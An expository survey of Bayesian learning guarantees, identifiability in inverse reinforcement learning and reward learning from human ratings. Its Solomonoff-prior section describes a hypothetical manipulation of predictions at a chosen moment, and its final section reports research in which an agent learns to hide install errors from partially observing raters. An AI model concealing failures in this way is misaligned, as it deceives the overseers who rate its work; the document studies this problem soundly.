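3. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its successive symbols, so its logarithm is a sum. The divergence for the whole string is therefore the sum of the expected divergences of the single predictions.
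4. The squared error of a prediction is the sum, over the possible symbols, of the squared difference between the true and the predicted probability. It never exceeds the divergence of that prediction.

So the expected squared errors add up to at most ln(1/w), however long the predictor runs. A prior weight of 2^-100 limits the total to about 69. In Solomonoff's prior, the weight of a process is roughly 2^-K, where K is the length in bits of its shortest program, so *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the limit as K·ln 2 plus a constant.

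The reason is easiest to see when the true sequence is deterministic. Whenever the predictor gives the correct next symbol a probability of one half or less, the posterior weight of the truth at least doubles. If that weight starts at 2^-100, it can double at most 100 times, because it cannot exceed 1.

This guarantee applies to the exact mixture, and a trained model can only approximate it. Li and Teng consider a model whose expected log loss exceeds the mixture's by at most η bits. They prove that its extra error can be as large as a constant times η/w in the true process, even though it is only of order η when averaged over processes drawn from the prior. If η is 0.001 and w is 2^-100, η/w is about 10^27, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful. Their proof uses a string that the true process always produces but that has very low probability under the mixture. If a model guesses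 at random for a long stretch after this string, its average loss over the prior barely increases, but in the true process it makes an error of one half at every step of the stretch. A tiny prior weight for the truth is therefore enough for an exact Bayesian, but an approximate one may need a much larger weight.

### Merging and consistency

The error bound is about the next symbol. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about the whole future. Let Q be the true process and P the predictor's distribution. The theorem has two conditions:

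- P and Q are countably additive, meaning that the probability that one of infinitely many mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities.
- Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, meaning that any event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q.

If Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, then P merges with Q with Q-probability 1. This means that the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any future event, given the data so far, shrinks to zero. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and testing opinions*, show that absolute continuity is essentially necessary as well as sufficient.

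Putting positive prior weight w on the truth guarantees absolute continuity, because P then gives every event at least w times its true probability. A continuous prior may not guarantee it, as an example in QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* shows. A coin lands heads with probability 0.65, and the observers' priors are spread smoothly over all possible biases. With true probability 1, the long-run frequency of heads is exactly 0.65, but the observers give this event probability 0, so the theorem does not apply.

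Their predictions for the next flip still converge to 0.65, but for other reasons. In QuantEcon's simulation, two observers initially put the probability of heads at 0.11 and 0.89. After 600 flips, both put it close to 0.65, and the largest difference between their probabilities for future events had fallen from 0.99 to 0.23.

Some proposed safety guarantees for AI rely on results like Joseph Doob's 1949 consistency theorem, which is about finding the true hypothesis. As stated in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018), the theorem assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution, that this distribution depends on the parameter in a measurable way (a technical requirement), and that the parameter is identifiable. Under these conditions, there is a set of parameters with prior probability 1 such that, if the true parameter is in the set, the posterior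 concentrates in ever smaller neighbourhoods of it. The proof needs identifiability to work back from the distribution of the observations to the parameter, which is the second of Koopmans's two steps.

Doob's set has prior probability 1, so it must contain every hypothesis with positive prior weight. With a continuous parameter, the true value might be an exception that lies outside the set, and the theorem doesn't show which values are exceptions. Critics have pointed out that a prior concentrated on a single value satisfies the theorem but fails at every other value. Miller replies that this is a fault of the prior. If a model has finitely many parameters and the prior is positive everywhere, the exceptions have total volume zero. With infinitely many parameters, the set of exceptions can be very large even for a prior that seems sensible.

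Bariletto, Flores and Walker (2025), in *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability*, trace such failures to identifiability. They occur when a model contains probability densities that oscillate faster and faster around the true one. The probabilities these densities give to intervals approach the true probabilities, but the densities themselves do not approach the true density. Bariletto and colleagues think this can easily happen in models with infinitely many parameters. They argue that in a model with finitely many, somebody would have to know the true density already and build the oscillations around it.

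### Equivalent hypotheses keep their odds

Neither the error bound nor the merging theorem requires identifiability, so the predictor does not have to find out which of several observationally equivalent hypotheses is true. Such hypotheses make prediction easier. If ten hypotheses, each with weight 2^-100, all match the true process, the first step of the proof can use their combined weight, which lowers the bound on total error from about 69 to 67.

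The analyst of faulty reports is an extreme case. If the only candidates are an event rate of 0.3 with perfect reporting and a rate of 0.2 with one report in six wrong, and one of them is true, the analyst's total error is zero, but the odds between them never change.

Solomonoff's prior ranks equivalent hypotheses by giving more weight to those with shorter programs. Program length depends on the programming language, though changing the language changes lengths by at most a constant. This hardly matters for prediction, because data can overcome any fixed difference in weight between hypotheses that predict differently. But data cannot change the relative weights of equivalent hypotheses, so a change of language may permanently reverse which one the predictor favours.

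Pomatto and colleagues describe a stranger case that can arise without countable additivity. Two opinions can then assign the same probability to every finite history but different probabilities to events that depend on the whole infinite sequence. If a person averages the two, the resulting opinion will not merge with either, because every finite set of data supports both equally.

### One mistake at a chosen moment

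The error bound limits the total error but doesn't control when the errors happen. Suppose a false hypothesis makes the same predictions as the truth until step T, then predicts the wrong symbol with certainty. The odds between the two hypotheses cannot change before T. If the false one has 99 times the weight of the truth and no other hypothesis matters, the predictor will give the correct symbol a probability of 0.01 at step T. The squared error at that step is about 1.96, well within a total of 69. Seeing the correct symbol then rules out the false hypothesis, but too late for any decision that relied on the prediction at step T.

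*Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* studies the errors made after a given time. Restarting the earlier derivation at that time replaces the prior weight of the truth with its posterior weight. In the example, the posterior weight is 0.01, so the remaining error is at most ln 100, or about 4.6, which is large enough to allow the mistake. The predictor cannot calculate this limit without knowing which hypothesis is true.

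A preference for short programs normally gives some protection, because a program that copies the truth and then departs from it at step T has to specify T. If that takes 20 extra bits, the false hypothesis has about a millionth of the truth's weight. Paul Christiano has argued that some false hypotheses could avoid this penalty, and *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) explains the argument at length.

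Some very short programs simulate whole universes. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow a few simple rules, produces complex behaviour. Intelligent beings might evolve in one of these universes and realise that people elsewhere could be using Solomonoff's prior to make important decisions. They could make part of their universe reproduce the data those people see, then alter the data only when a decision depends on the next prediction. The program would not need to specify T, because the beings inside the simulation would choose it.

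The true hypothesis also needs bits to specify the laws of physics and where in the universe the data come from. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, explains why the false hypothesis may need fewer bits to locate the data. The beings would imitate only data that decision makers see, whereas the true hypothesis has to pick out one sensor from a universe that consists mostly of places like dust clouds and the insides of stars. If this saves more bits than it takes to describe the other universe, the false hypothesis will outweigh the true one.

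The main reply is that the other universe would have to meet many conditions for this to happen. According to Wyeth, it must be simple and evolve life fairly early, and its inhabitants must have enormous computing power and care about influencing universes they can never visit. Hypotheses that predict interference also lose weight whenever an important moment passes without any. Wei Dai answers that the inhabitants could keep starting new simulations that match all the data so far. Wyeth responds that few moments have short descriptions, so predictions of interference must eventually become rare, although this could take many years.

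The blogger nostalgebraist raises a different objection in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*. Since Solomonoff's prior is uncomputable, beings inside a computer program can't, strictly speaking, use it or simulate anyone who does. This is a serious problem for the literal version of the argument, but it is less clear what follows for approximations, which are all that anyone in our universe could use. Wyeth concludes that the argument has no obvious logical flaw but that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

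Readers of Wyeth's post argued about whether the error bound already rules out this kind of manipulation. One trusted the bound. Another objected that an agent inside a hypothesis could wait as long as it wanted before making a false prediction, and said they might pay $400 for a post explaining why the bound prevents this. The objection is correct, because the bound allows a few serious mistakes at any time.

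The true and false hypotheses in this argument predict different things at step T, so they are not observationally equivalent. However, the observation that distinguishes them comes only when the harm is done.

### Actions that an agent never tries

A predictor receives the same data whatever it believes, but an agent's beliefs affect its actions and therefore what it observes. Suppose an agent can repeat a familiar action that gives a reward of 0.5 per step or switch permanently to an untried one. The agent assigns probability 0.4 to the untried action giving 1 at every step and probability 0.6 to it giving 0 at every step. It expects 0.4 per step from switching, so it stays with the familiar action. If the untried action would have given 1, the agent never learns this, even though its prior gave the true hypothesis probability 0.4.

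All the agent's predictions about the familiar action are correct, so nothing prompts it to change its mind. The two hypotheses make very different predictions about the untried action, but they agree on all the data this agent will ever collect.

The example depends on the switch being permanent. If the agent could go back after one bad step, trying the new action would be worthwhile even with only two steps left. The expected total would be 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1, compared with 1 for staying put. A Bayesian agent that plans ahead values information, but not enough to accept every irreversible risk.

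Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that this can happen to an agent whose prior includes every computable environment. They study AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which combines a prior like Solomonoff's with the goal of maximising expected future reward. As AIXI follows its policy, its estimate of how well that policy will do converges to the true value, but its estimates for actions it doesn't take need not.

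Their main construction is the dogmatic prior, which can be built for any computable policy π (a rule for selecting actions). It combines an ordinary mixture ξ over all computable environments with a new environment ν. This new environment behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever after the agent first departs from π. The prior puts weight 1/2 on ν and ε/2 on ξ, for some small ε.

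While the agent follows π, both ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it sees, so their relative weights never change. With ε = 0.01, the agent remains about 99 percent sure that any departure would be ruinous. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so departing is worth at most 0.01/1.01, or just under 0.01, and the agent will follow π whenever it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. Suppose the task is to predict random-looking bits and π gets every third bit right. AIXI with this prior would keep following π and be right a third of the time, even though guessing by coin flip would be right half the time.

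The true environment has positive weight throughout. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the construction by pairing each environment in the class with a much more heavily weighted copy that punishes departures from π.

Leike and Hutter also describe an indifference prior for agents with a limited lifetime. It scrambles the agent's actions with random bits, so every action leads to the same expected reward.

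These priors are artificial, and Leike and Hutter regard the programming languages behind them as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. The choice of language hardly matters for prediction, because it changes the total error only by a constant. Leike and Hutter show that no such result is possible for AIXI. A Bayesian agent does eventually do as well as possible in some settings, including some where it can recover from any action and cares enough about the distant future.

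The usual remedy is to make the agent explore more than its own calculations recommend. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp does this, and in every environment in the class the average gap between its policy and the best available one shrinks to zero. Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. They also note that it can close the gap by falling into a trap, because once nothing better is available, even a terrible outcome counts as the best possible. In the earlier example, an agent forced to explore would learn the truth about the untried action, but with probability 0.6 it would be left with nothing forever.

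### When the truth is outside the class

None of these guarantees applies if the prior gives the truth no weight. Robert Berk showed in 1966 that the posterior then concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, provided the observations are independent draws from one distribution and some regularity conditions hold. Several hypotheses may be equally close.

With other kinds of data, the posterior may never settle. Suppose a learner assumes that coin flips are independent with a fixed bias, but the flips really come in runs that double in length: 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on. The learner's probability of heads will swing between about one third and two thirds forever. At the end of each run, the learner favours the side that has just come up, but every flip in the next run lands on the other side.

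Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to deal with worlds that are too complex for any of the learner's hypotheses. In a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Kosoy said that ordinary Bayesian agents have "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a convex set of probability distributions, meaning a set that contains every weighted average of its members. For example, one hypothesis might be that every even-numbered bit in a sequence is zero, with no restriction on the other bits. An agent can learn and use this hypothesis even if the other bits follow no computable pattern.

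The agent has a prior over these sets and, within each set, judges an action by its worst expected result (the maximin rule). This can make its decisions depend less on arbitrary prior odds.

But infra-Bayesianism does not help an agent find out which of several equivalent hypotheses is true. If the two hypotheses about the untried action go into one set, the worst case for switching is a reward of zero forever, so the agent would refuse to switch even if the familiar action gave only 0.1. An ordinary Bayesian would expect 0.4 from switching and take the risk. If the two hypotheses stay separate in the prior, the agent also expects 0.4, and the odds between the hypotheses do not change while it keeps to the familiar action.

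## Inferring a person's goals from their behaviour

In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer knows how the world works, watches somebody act in it, and tries to infer what they want. This is the reverse of the problem facing an agent that knows its goal but has to learn about the world. Engineers use it when a goal is easier to demonstrate than to write down, as in driving. Economists have long studied a similar problem, for example when they estimate what workers value from the jobs they accept. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the standard models in the two fields are the same.

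### States, actions and rewards

At each step the person is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a), and moves to a next state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A reward t steps in the future counts g^t times as much as one now, where the discount g is between 0 and 1. Q(s, a) is the largest total of discounted rewards the person can expect if they start with action a in state s. The observer sees the states and actions but never the rewards.

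Most methods assume that the person is noisily optimal, choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)). The worse an action is, the less likely the person is to choose it.

Suppose there are two states, A and B, and the discount is 0.9. In A, the person can wait, which keeps them in A, or move to B by walking or by pressing a button marked "move". Once in B, they stay there whatever they do. The true reward is 1 for each step in B and 0 for each step in A. Being in B is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so leaving A is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and waiting one step before leaving is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. A noisily optimal person in A waits about 17 percent of the time and otherwise walks or presses the button equally often.

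### Changing the reward without changing the behaviour

Let F assign any number to each state, and add g·F(next state) − F(state) to the reward for every step. Along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the additions come to

[g·F(s₁) − F(s₀)] + g[g·F(s₂) − F(s₁)] + g²[g·F(s₃) − F(s₂)] + … = −F(s₀)

The positive part of each bracket cancels the negative part of the next, and the remainder shrinks to zero because g is less than 1. Every course of action that starts in s₀ therefore loses the same amount, F(s₀). In any state, Q falls by the same amount for every action, so the action probabilities don't change.

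This is called reward shaping, and engineers use it to speed up training. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that it preserves the best policy. They also showed that, without further assumptions about the environment, the only other change guaranteed to do so is multiplying the reward by a positive number.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) determines exactly which rewards are consistent with the behaviour of one noisily optimal agent in one known environment. The agent also gets a bonus for varying its actions, which doesn't affect the argument above. For every way of assigning long-run values to the states, exactly one reward produces the observed behaviour, and these rewards differ from one another only by shaping. With 10 states and 4 actions, for example, the reward consists of 40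 numbers. The four action probabilities in each state must add up to one, so the behaviour gives only 30 independent numbers, which leaves one number per state free.

Every shaped version of the true reward produces the same observed behaviour as the true reward itself, so even a Bayesian observer whose prior covers every possible reward can't single out the true one.

### A button that stops working

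If F(A) = 0 and F(B) = 10, the altered reward is 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 for either way of leaving A, 0 for waiting, and 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0 for each step in B. It rewards moving from A to B but not staying in B. But leaving A is still worth 9 and waiting first is still worth 8.1, so the person behaves exactly as before.

Now suppose the button breaks, so that pressing it leaves the person in A. Under the true reward, the best action is now to walk. But if the observer has recorded the altered reward as a table of states and actions, that table still gives a reward of 9 for pressing the button. Pressing it forever is worth 9 + 8.1 + 7.29 + … = 90, while walking is worth only 9, so a robot that had learned this table would press the broken button forever.

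Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) explain the general reason in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A reward shaped to fit the old consequences of actions is no longer equivalent to the true reward when those consequences change. Cao and colleagues connect the problem to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people's decision rules change when policy changes, so a model that merely fits their past decisions will mislead policymakers. They also point out that many methods tacitly treat the person as short-sighted. In this example, such a method would conclude that the person likes pressing the button.

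Some changes, such as removing the button, are harmless. Walking would then be optimal under both rewards, because the remaining actions would still lead where they led before and the shaping terms would still cancel. Shaping lowers the value of every policy by the same amount, so the difference in value between two policies is identified even though the reward is not. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) estimate such differences by using the logarithm of the observed action probabilities as a stand-in reward. They have to assume the discount and fix the scale of the noise, since neither can be determined from the choices alone.

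### What each kind of data leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives a way to tell in advance whether an ambiguity will matter. It treats a source of data as a function from rewards to observations, and a use as a function from rewards to whatever one wants to know, such as the best policy. The source is good enough for the use if any two rewards that produce the same observations also give the same answer.

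By this standard, a person's mistakes are informative. In A, the noisy person waits about 0.41 times as often as they walk, which is exp(−0.9), so the observer can infer that waiting is 0.9 worse for them than walking. A perfectly optimal person would never wait, and would behave the same way whether the reward in B were 1 or 1,000. People's comparisons between pieces of behaviour can reveal even more, if their errors follow the assumed pattern. However, the optimal person's behaviour is enough to find the best policy in the same environment, as are nearly all the other sources that Skalse and colleagues study.

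When the environment changes, the old data can fail to determine an action's reward even if the reward also depends on the next state. Pressing the button and reaching B would then be a different entry from pressing it and staying in A. The shaping in the example would do no harm, because the second entry would be 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0. But nobody has ever pressed the button and stayed in A, so the data allow any number for that entry. Skalse and colleagues prove this in general. Wherever the consequences of an action change, for any average payoff there is a reward that fits all the old data and gives the action that payoff. The learner's behaviour then depends on its inductive bias.

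They also prove that combining two sources of data helps when each resolves an ambiguity that the other does not. They suggest collecting data from several environments, because within a single environment most sources leave much the same ambiguities.

### Ways to recover the reward

The observer can get a separating observation by also watching an impatient person with the same true reward but a discount of 0.5. Under the true reward, B is worth 2 to this person, leaving A is worth 1, and waiting first is worth 0.5, so they wait about 23 percent of the time. Under the altered reward, leaving would be worth 9 and waiting first 4.5, so they would wait less than 1 percent of the time.

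Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can determine a reward up to an added constant from the behaviour of two agents who share it, if the agents have different discounts or act in sufficiently different environments. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition on the environments: identification fails if some shaping in one environment changes the reward in the same way as some shaping in the other.

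Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) show in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an observer can check this condition before collecting any data, by finding the rank of a matrix built from the discounts and the consequences of each action. In the example, two discounts are enough only because the person can wait. If walking and pressing the button were the only options, both would always lead to B, and no pair of discounts would help.

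Rolland and colleagues also show that no number of agents is enough to identify the reward when part of the state changes by itself, like the weather. People who hate rain but can't affect it act just like people who don't mind it. The difference matters when somebody has to choose where they should live. Full identification isn't always necessary, though. Rolland and colleagues give a condition under which any reward that fits two agents will produce the best policy in a third environment.

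In practice, the weakest assumption is probably that the two agents want the same thing. A patient person and an impatient one may well have different goals, in which case an observer who attributes the whole difference in their behaviour to patience will infer a reward that neither of them has.

Observing behaviour before a deadline can avoid this problem, because it requires only one person. Under the true reward, nobody in A has a reason to leave just before the deadline, since any reward for being in B would come too late. The altered reward would still give 9 for leaving. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour up to a known deadline identifies the reward up to a constant if the reward does not change over time, the final reward is known, and the person's options are varied enough.

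If the reward can change over time, the ambiguity returns. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, choose the reward that changes least often among those that fit the behaviour, and give an efficient algorithm that finds it exactly. They also consider rewards built from as few underlying features as possible. Both preferences are reasonable when goals are stable or simple, but we can't confirm from the behaviour alone that they are.

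Another approach is to restrict what the reward can depend on. Fu and colleagues let it depend only on the current state. This excludes the altered reward, which gives different values to walking and waiting in A. They prove that, under a condition on how actions connect the states, a state-only reward that explains the behaviour stays correct when the consequences of actions change. In their experiments, such rewards still led to good or nearly optimal behaviour in altered environments where less restricted methods failed. But the proof applies only if the true reward also depends only on the state. If the person finds walking tiring, the true reward is outside the hypothesis class, so the restriction improves identifiability but loses realizability. Kang adds that Fu and colleagues' algorithm also requires actions with deterministic outcomes and training that reaches an exact optimum.

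Economists usually fix the reward of one action in each state instead. In a classic study of when to replace bus engines, the payoff for replacing an engine was specified in the model rather than estimated. Kang shows that fixing one action's reward in this way determines all the other rewards, and calls it a normalisation because it doesn't restrict which behaviour the model can describe.

A normalisation can still give the wrong advice when the consequences of actions change. Suppose the observer in the example sets the reward for waiting to zero in both states, which seems harmless. The only reward that fits is then the altered one, which assigns 9 to pressing the button. A normalisation is safe under such changes only if the number it assigns is true.

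### When the person may not be rational

All these methods assume that the observer knows how the person turns goals into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes a person as a reward paired with a planner, which is a function that maps a reward to a policy. The planner contains all the person's skills and biases, and the observer sees only the policy.

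Somebody who always walks from A to B fits at least four pairs:

| How the person chooses | What the person wants |
|---|---|
| Takes the best action | To be in B |
| Takes the worst action | To avoid B |
| Follows a fixed habit, whatever the reward | Nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | To do exactly what they do |

Every reward fits the observed policy when paired with a suitable planner, and one can always invent such a planner. Observing the person in more environments helped with shaping, but it doesn't necessarily help here. A person who always picks the worst way to avoid B will behave, in every environment, like a person who always picks the best way to reach it. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a machine does on the person's behalf, its shortfall is at least half the largest possible under some reward that fits the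 behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations does not solve this, and that it fails in two ways. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program, as Solomonoff's prior does.

The first concerns the bottom two rows of the table. Applying a planner to its reward produces the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. The habit pair and the immediate-reward pair each add only a line or so of code to the policy, so they are about as simple as possible. The true pair has to include more, such as the strength of each bias. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true pair is more complex and give several arguments for this, but they don't prove it.

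The second failure does not depend on a conjecture. If a planner and a reward together fit the behaviour, reversing both gives another pair that fits. The reversal takes hardly any code, so simplicity gives almost no reason to prefer one pair to the other.

### Do ordinary assumptions about people solve the problem?

People infer each other's goals every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which they did not learn from observation. Even a very weak one, that people do better than chance at getting what they want, is enough to rule out the hypothesis that someone always takes the worst action for their goals. Common sense can therefore work in practice, but it relies partly on these assumptions, so it matters how precise and accurate they are.

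Common sense is not very precise. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments in which people disagreed about the rational choice between certain gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Americans and Indians also gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Asking people what they want is useful, but their answers are behaviour too, so the observer has to assume that they are sincere and know what they want. The answers can also depend on trivial details such as the order of the questions.

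Noisy optimality, the assumption that people choose better actions more often, is precise but often false. Suppose somebody in place A wants to be in place B but keeps putting off leaving, and waits 80 percent of the time. An observer who assumes noisy optimality, and that reward depends only on where the person is, will conclude that this person prefers A. Further observation will only make the observer more confident. Modelling procrastination would help here, but somebody has to know which biases to include.

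Good statistical guarantees do not remove this difficulty. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that when rewards are weighted sums of known features, the learned policy's excess error over the best policy in the class shrinks in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations. This holds even if no reward in the class explains the person's behaviour. In that case the learner converges to the best-fitting reward, which need not resemble anything the person wants. The paper's measure of error in the reward also gives no weight to changes that leave behaviour the same.

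### People who are still learning

Someone trying out film genres may watch several bad comedies before discovering that they prefer thrillers. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* what an observer can infer from the behaviour of a person who doesn't yet know what they like.

A no-regret learner's average shortfall, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks to zero over time. An observer who predicts that the learner's latest choice is their favourite does almost as well as the learner. But no method can reliably recover how much the learner likes each option, because someone who ends up watching only thrillers may like them slightly or vastly more than comedies.

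The other kind of learner stays noisily optimal with respect to its estimates of the rewards, which gradually become accurate. The observer can then recover the rewards from how often the learner chooses each option, if the sum of the rewards is known. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that a similar guarantee holds for predicting this learner's best action or action probabilities, but this is still an open problem.

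### Opponents who respond

In a game, the observer's behaviour affects what the other player reveals. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies games in which a leader commits to a policy and a noisily optimal follower responds to it. One example is a wildlife agency that has to infer what poachers care about to plan its patrols.

Suppose poachers choose between a northern and a southern site. The north is worth 1 more to them, and meeting a patrol reduces the value of a trip by c. If rangers spend half their days at each site, the risk is the same at both, so c has no effect on the choice. Poachers go north about 73 percent of the time whether c is 0 or 4, and the rangers can't work out which it is from records of these choices, however many records they have. If the rangers instead spend three quarters of their days in the north, the share of trips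 to the north stays at 73 percent if c is 0 but falls to 27 percent if c is 4.

Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, no single fixed policy lets the leader learn the follower's reward, even with unlimited observations, so the leader has to vary its policy. They also propose a weaker aim than recovering the reward, called strategic identifiability. Under this aim, the learned reward can be wrong as long as it leads the leader to a policy that does nearly as well as the best one against the real follower.

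Their algorithm chooses informative policies for the leader, and the leader's shortfall shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of rounds. They prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the hardest games. The guarantee assumes that the follower's reward is a weighted sum of known features and the follower responds to each policy according to that reward. Poachers who realised that the agency was experimenting might do better by misleading it, for instance by pretending not to fear the patrols.

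## Inferring preferences from human ratings

People can often recognise good work that they couldn't produce themselves, so chatbot developers collect ratings as well as demonstrations. A rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. A reward model, usually a language model adapted to output a single number, learns to give higher scores to the responses that raters pick. The developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

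### What comparisons determine

Most reward models rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses, the probability that a rater picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(r(A) − r(B))))

where β measures how reliably raters pick the better response. When β is zero they choose at random. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

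If raters pick A over B 73 percent of the time, then β·(r(A) − r(B)) is 1, where r is the reward and β is higher when raters are less noisy. The reward difference is 1 if β is 1, but only 0.5 if β is 2. Even unlimited comparisons therefore determine reward differences only up to a common scale, unless the raters' noise level is known. The scale matters because RLHF usually penalises a chatbot for drifting too far from its original behaviour, and doubling every reward has the same effect as halving that penalty.

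Comparisons also can't determine a constant added to every score. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that the constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, since raters compare only responses to the same prompt. This never changes which response is best, but it causes trouble when combining several reward models. If one model scores two responses at 2 and 3 and another scores them at 12 and 13, the models agree completely, yet taking the lower score for each response would always ignore the second model. Eisenstein and colleagues fix the constant by adding a small training penalty that pulls the scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

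Raters' mistakes can show how strongly they prefer one option to another, just as demonstrators' mistakes can. A rater who always ranks A above B and B above C might value them at 1, 0.9 and 0, or at 1, 0.1 and 0. An agent that can either get B for certain or toss a coin between A and C should take B in the first case and toss the coin in the second. A noisy rater with β = 1 would pick B over C 71 percent of the time in the first case and 52 percent in the second. Skalse and colleagues warn that what we can learn from mistakes depends heavily on the form of the noise. If a rater presses the wrong button a tenth of the time regardless of how different the options are, the choices reveal only the ranking.

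Comparing short pieces of behaviour can also remove the shaping ambiguity that demonstrations leave. In the earlier example, the true reward was 1 for each step in B, while the altered reward gave 9 for moving there and nothing for staying. A rater with β = 1 who compares one step in B with one step waiting in A will prefer B 73 percent of the time under the true reward and 50 percent under the altered one. Comparing only complete histories that start in A would not help, because each of these histories has the same total under both rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons of all possible pieces determine the reward of everything that can happen in the environment, but not of things that can't happen, such as pressing the working button and staying in A.

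### Raters who see only part of what happened

All of this assumes that raters know what they are rating. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study raters who see only part of it and have to guess the rest. Let G(h) be the return of a history h, meaning its total reward, and let B(h | o) be the probability a rater gives to h after observing o. The rater then compares observations by their believed returns,

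Σ B(h | o)·G(h)

where the sum is over all histories h. Unlimited comparisons fix these averages, up to a constant. Any change to G that leaves every average the same has no effect on the ratings.

In the main example, an agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. Raters see only a log. The agent can run the normal command to install CUDA, or add a few characters that suppress any error message. If the log mentions only the driver, the agent may have stopped after installing it, or it may have tried to install CUDA, failed and hidden the error. Suppose raters consider these two possibilities equally likely, and that hiding an error carries a penalty of 1 in addition to the penalty for the failure.

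| After installing the driver | Log | True return | Believed return |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs | Two successes | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA fails openly | One success, one error | −4 | −4 |
| Agent stops | One success | 1 | −2 |
| CUDA fails, error hidden | One success | −5 | −2 |

If half of all attempts succeed, installing CUDA normally is worth 3.5 on average, and suppressing errors is worth 3. But a reward model trained on these ratings will assign suppression 4.5, because it scores a hidden failure at −2 instead of −5. The agent therefore learns to hide its errors. It would stop only if raters who see the short log assigned a probability of more than five sixths to a hidden error.

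Raters can also cause harm by being too suspicious. In a second example, the agent installs Python and then NumPy, a package for numerical work, and NumPy installs silently unless the agent asks for a long log that raters dislike reading. If raters tend to assume that silence means the agent skipped the step, the agent learns to produce the long log. Lang and colleagues prove that, when the log depends only on what happened, if standard training selects a worse policy over the best one, the worse policy makes raters overestimate its results more, or gives up real value so that they underestimate its results less, or both.

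### Modelling what raters believe

Standard training wrongly assumes that raters have seen everything, so its hypothesis class excludes the true account of how they choose. Giving the learner information about what raters believe can fix this, but may not be enough to identify the return.

If the learner knows that raters consider the two explanations of the short log equally likely, it can infer that stopping and failing secretly have an average return of −2, but not the return of each. Returns of −5 for stopping and 1 for failing secretly would fit the ratings as well as the true values do. Under those returns, suppressing errors would have an average return of 6 and a normal install only 3.5, so the agent would still suppress errors. Lang and colleagues simulated this case, and the learner that knew the raters' beliefs did choose to suppress errors.

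Lang and colleagues simulated four cases in all, using exact choice probabilities to eliminate sampling error. Standard training chose the wrong policy in all four, while modelling the raters' beliefs led to the right one in three. In one of those three, the ratings left the return ambiguous according to the theory, and they attributed the success to luck.

In the NumPy example, modelling beliefs removes the ambiguity completely. Skipping NumPy produces the same log as installing it silently, but raters can recognise the other histories. Because rewards add up over steps, the return for stopping after Python must equal the return for failing at NumPy after Python, plus the return for stopping at the start, minus the return for failing at NumPy at the start. That is 0 + 0 − (−1) = 1. If raters consider the two explanations of the silent log equally likely and value it at 3.5, a silent install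 must be worth 6. The same method fails for CUDA because an empty log could also hide a failed install, so the learner has no unambiguous history to start from.

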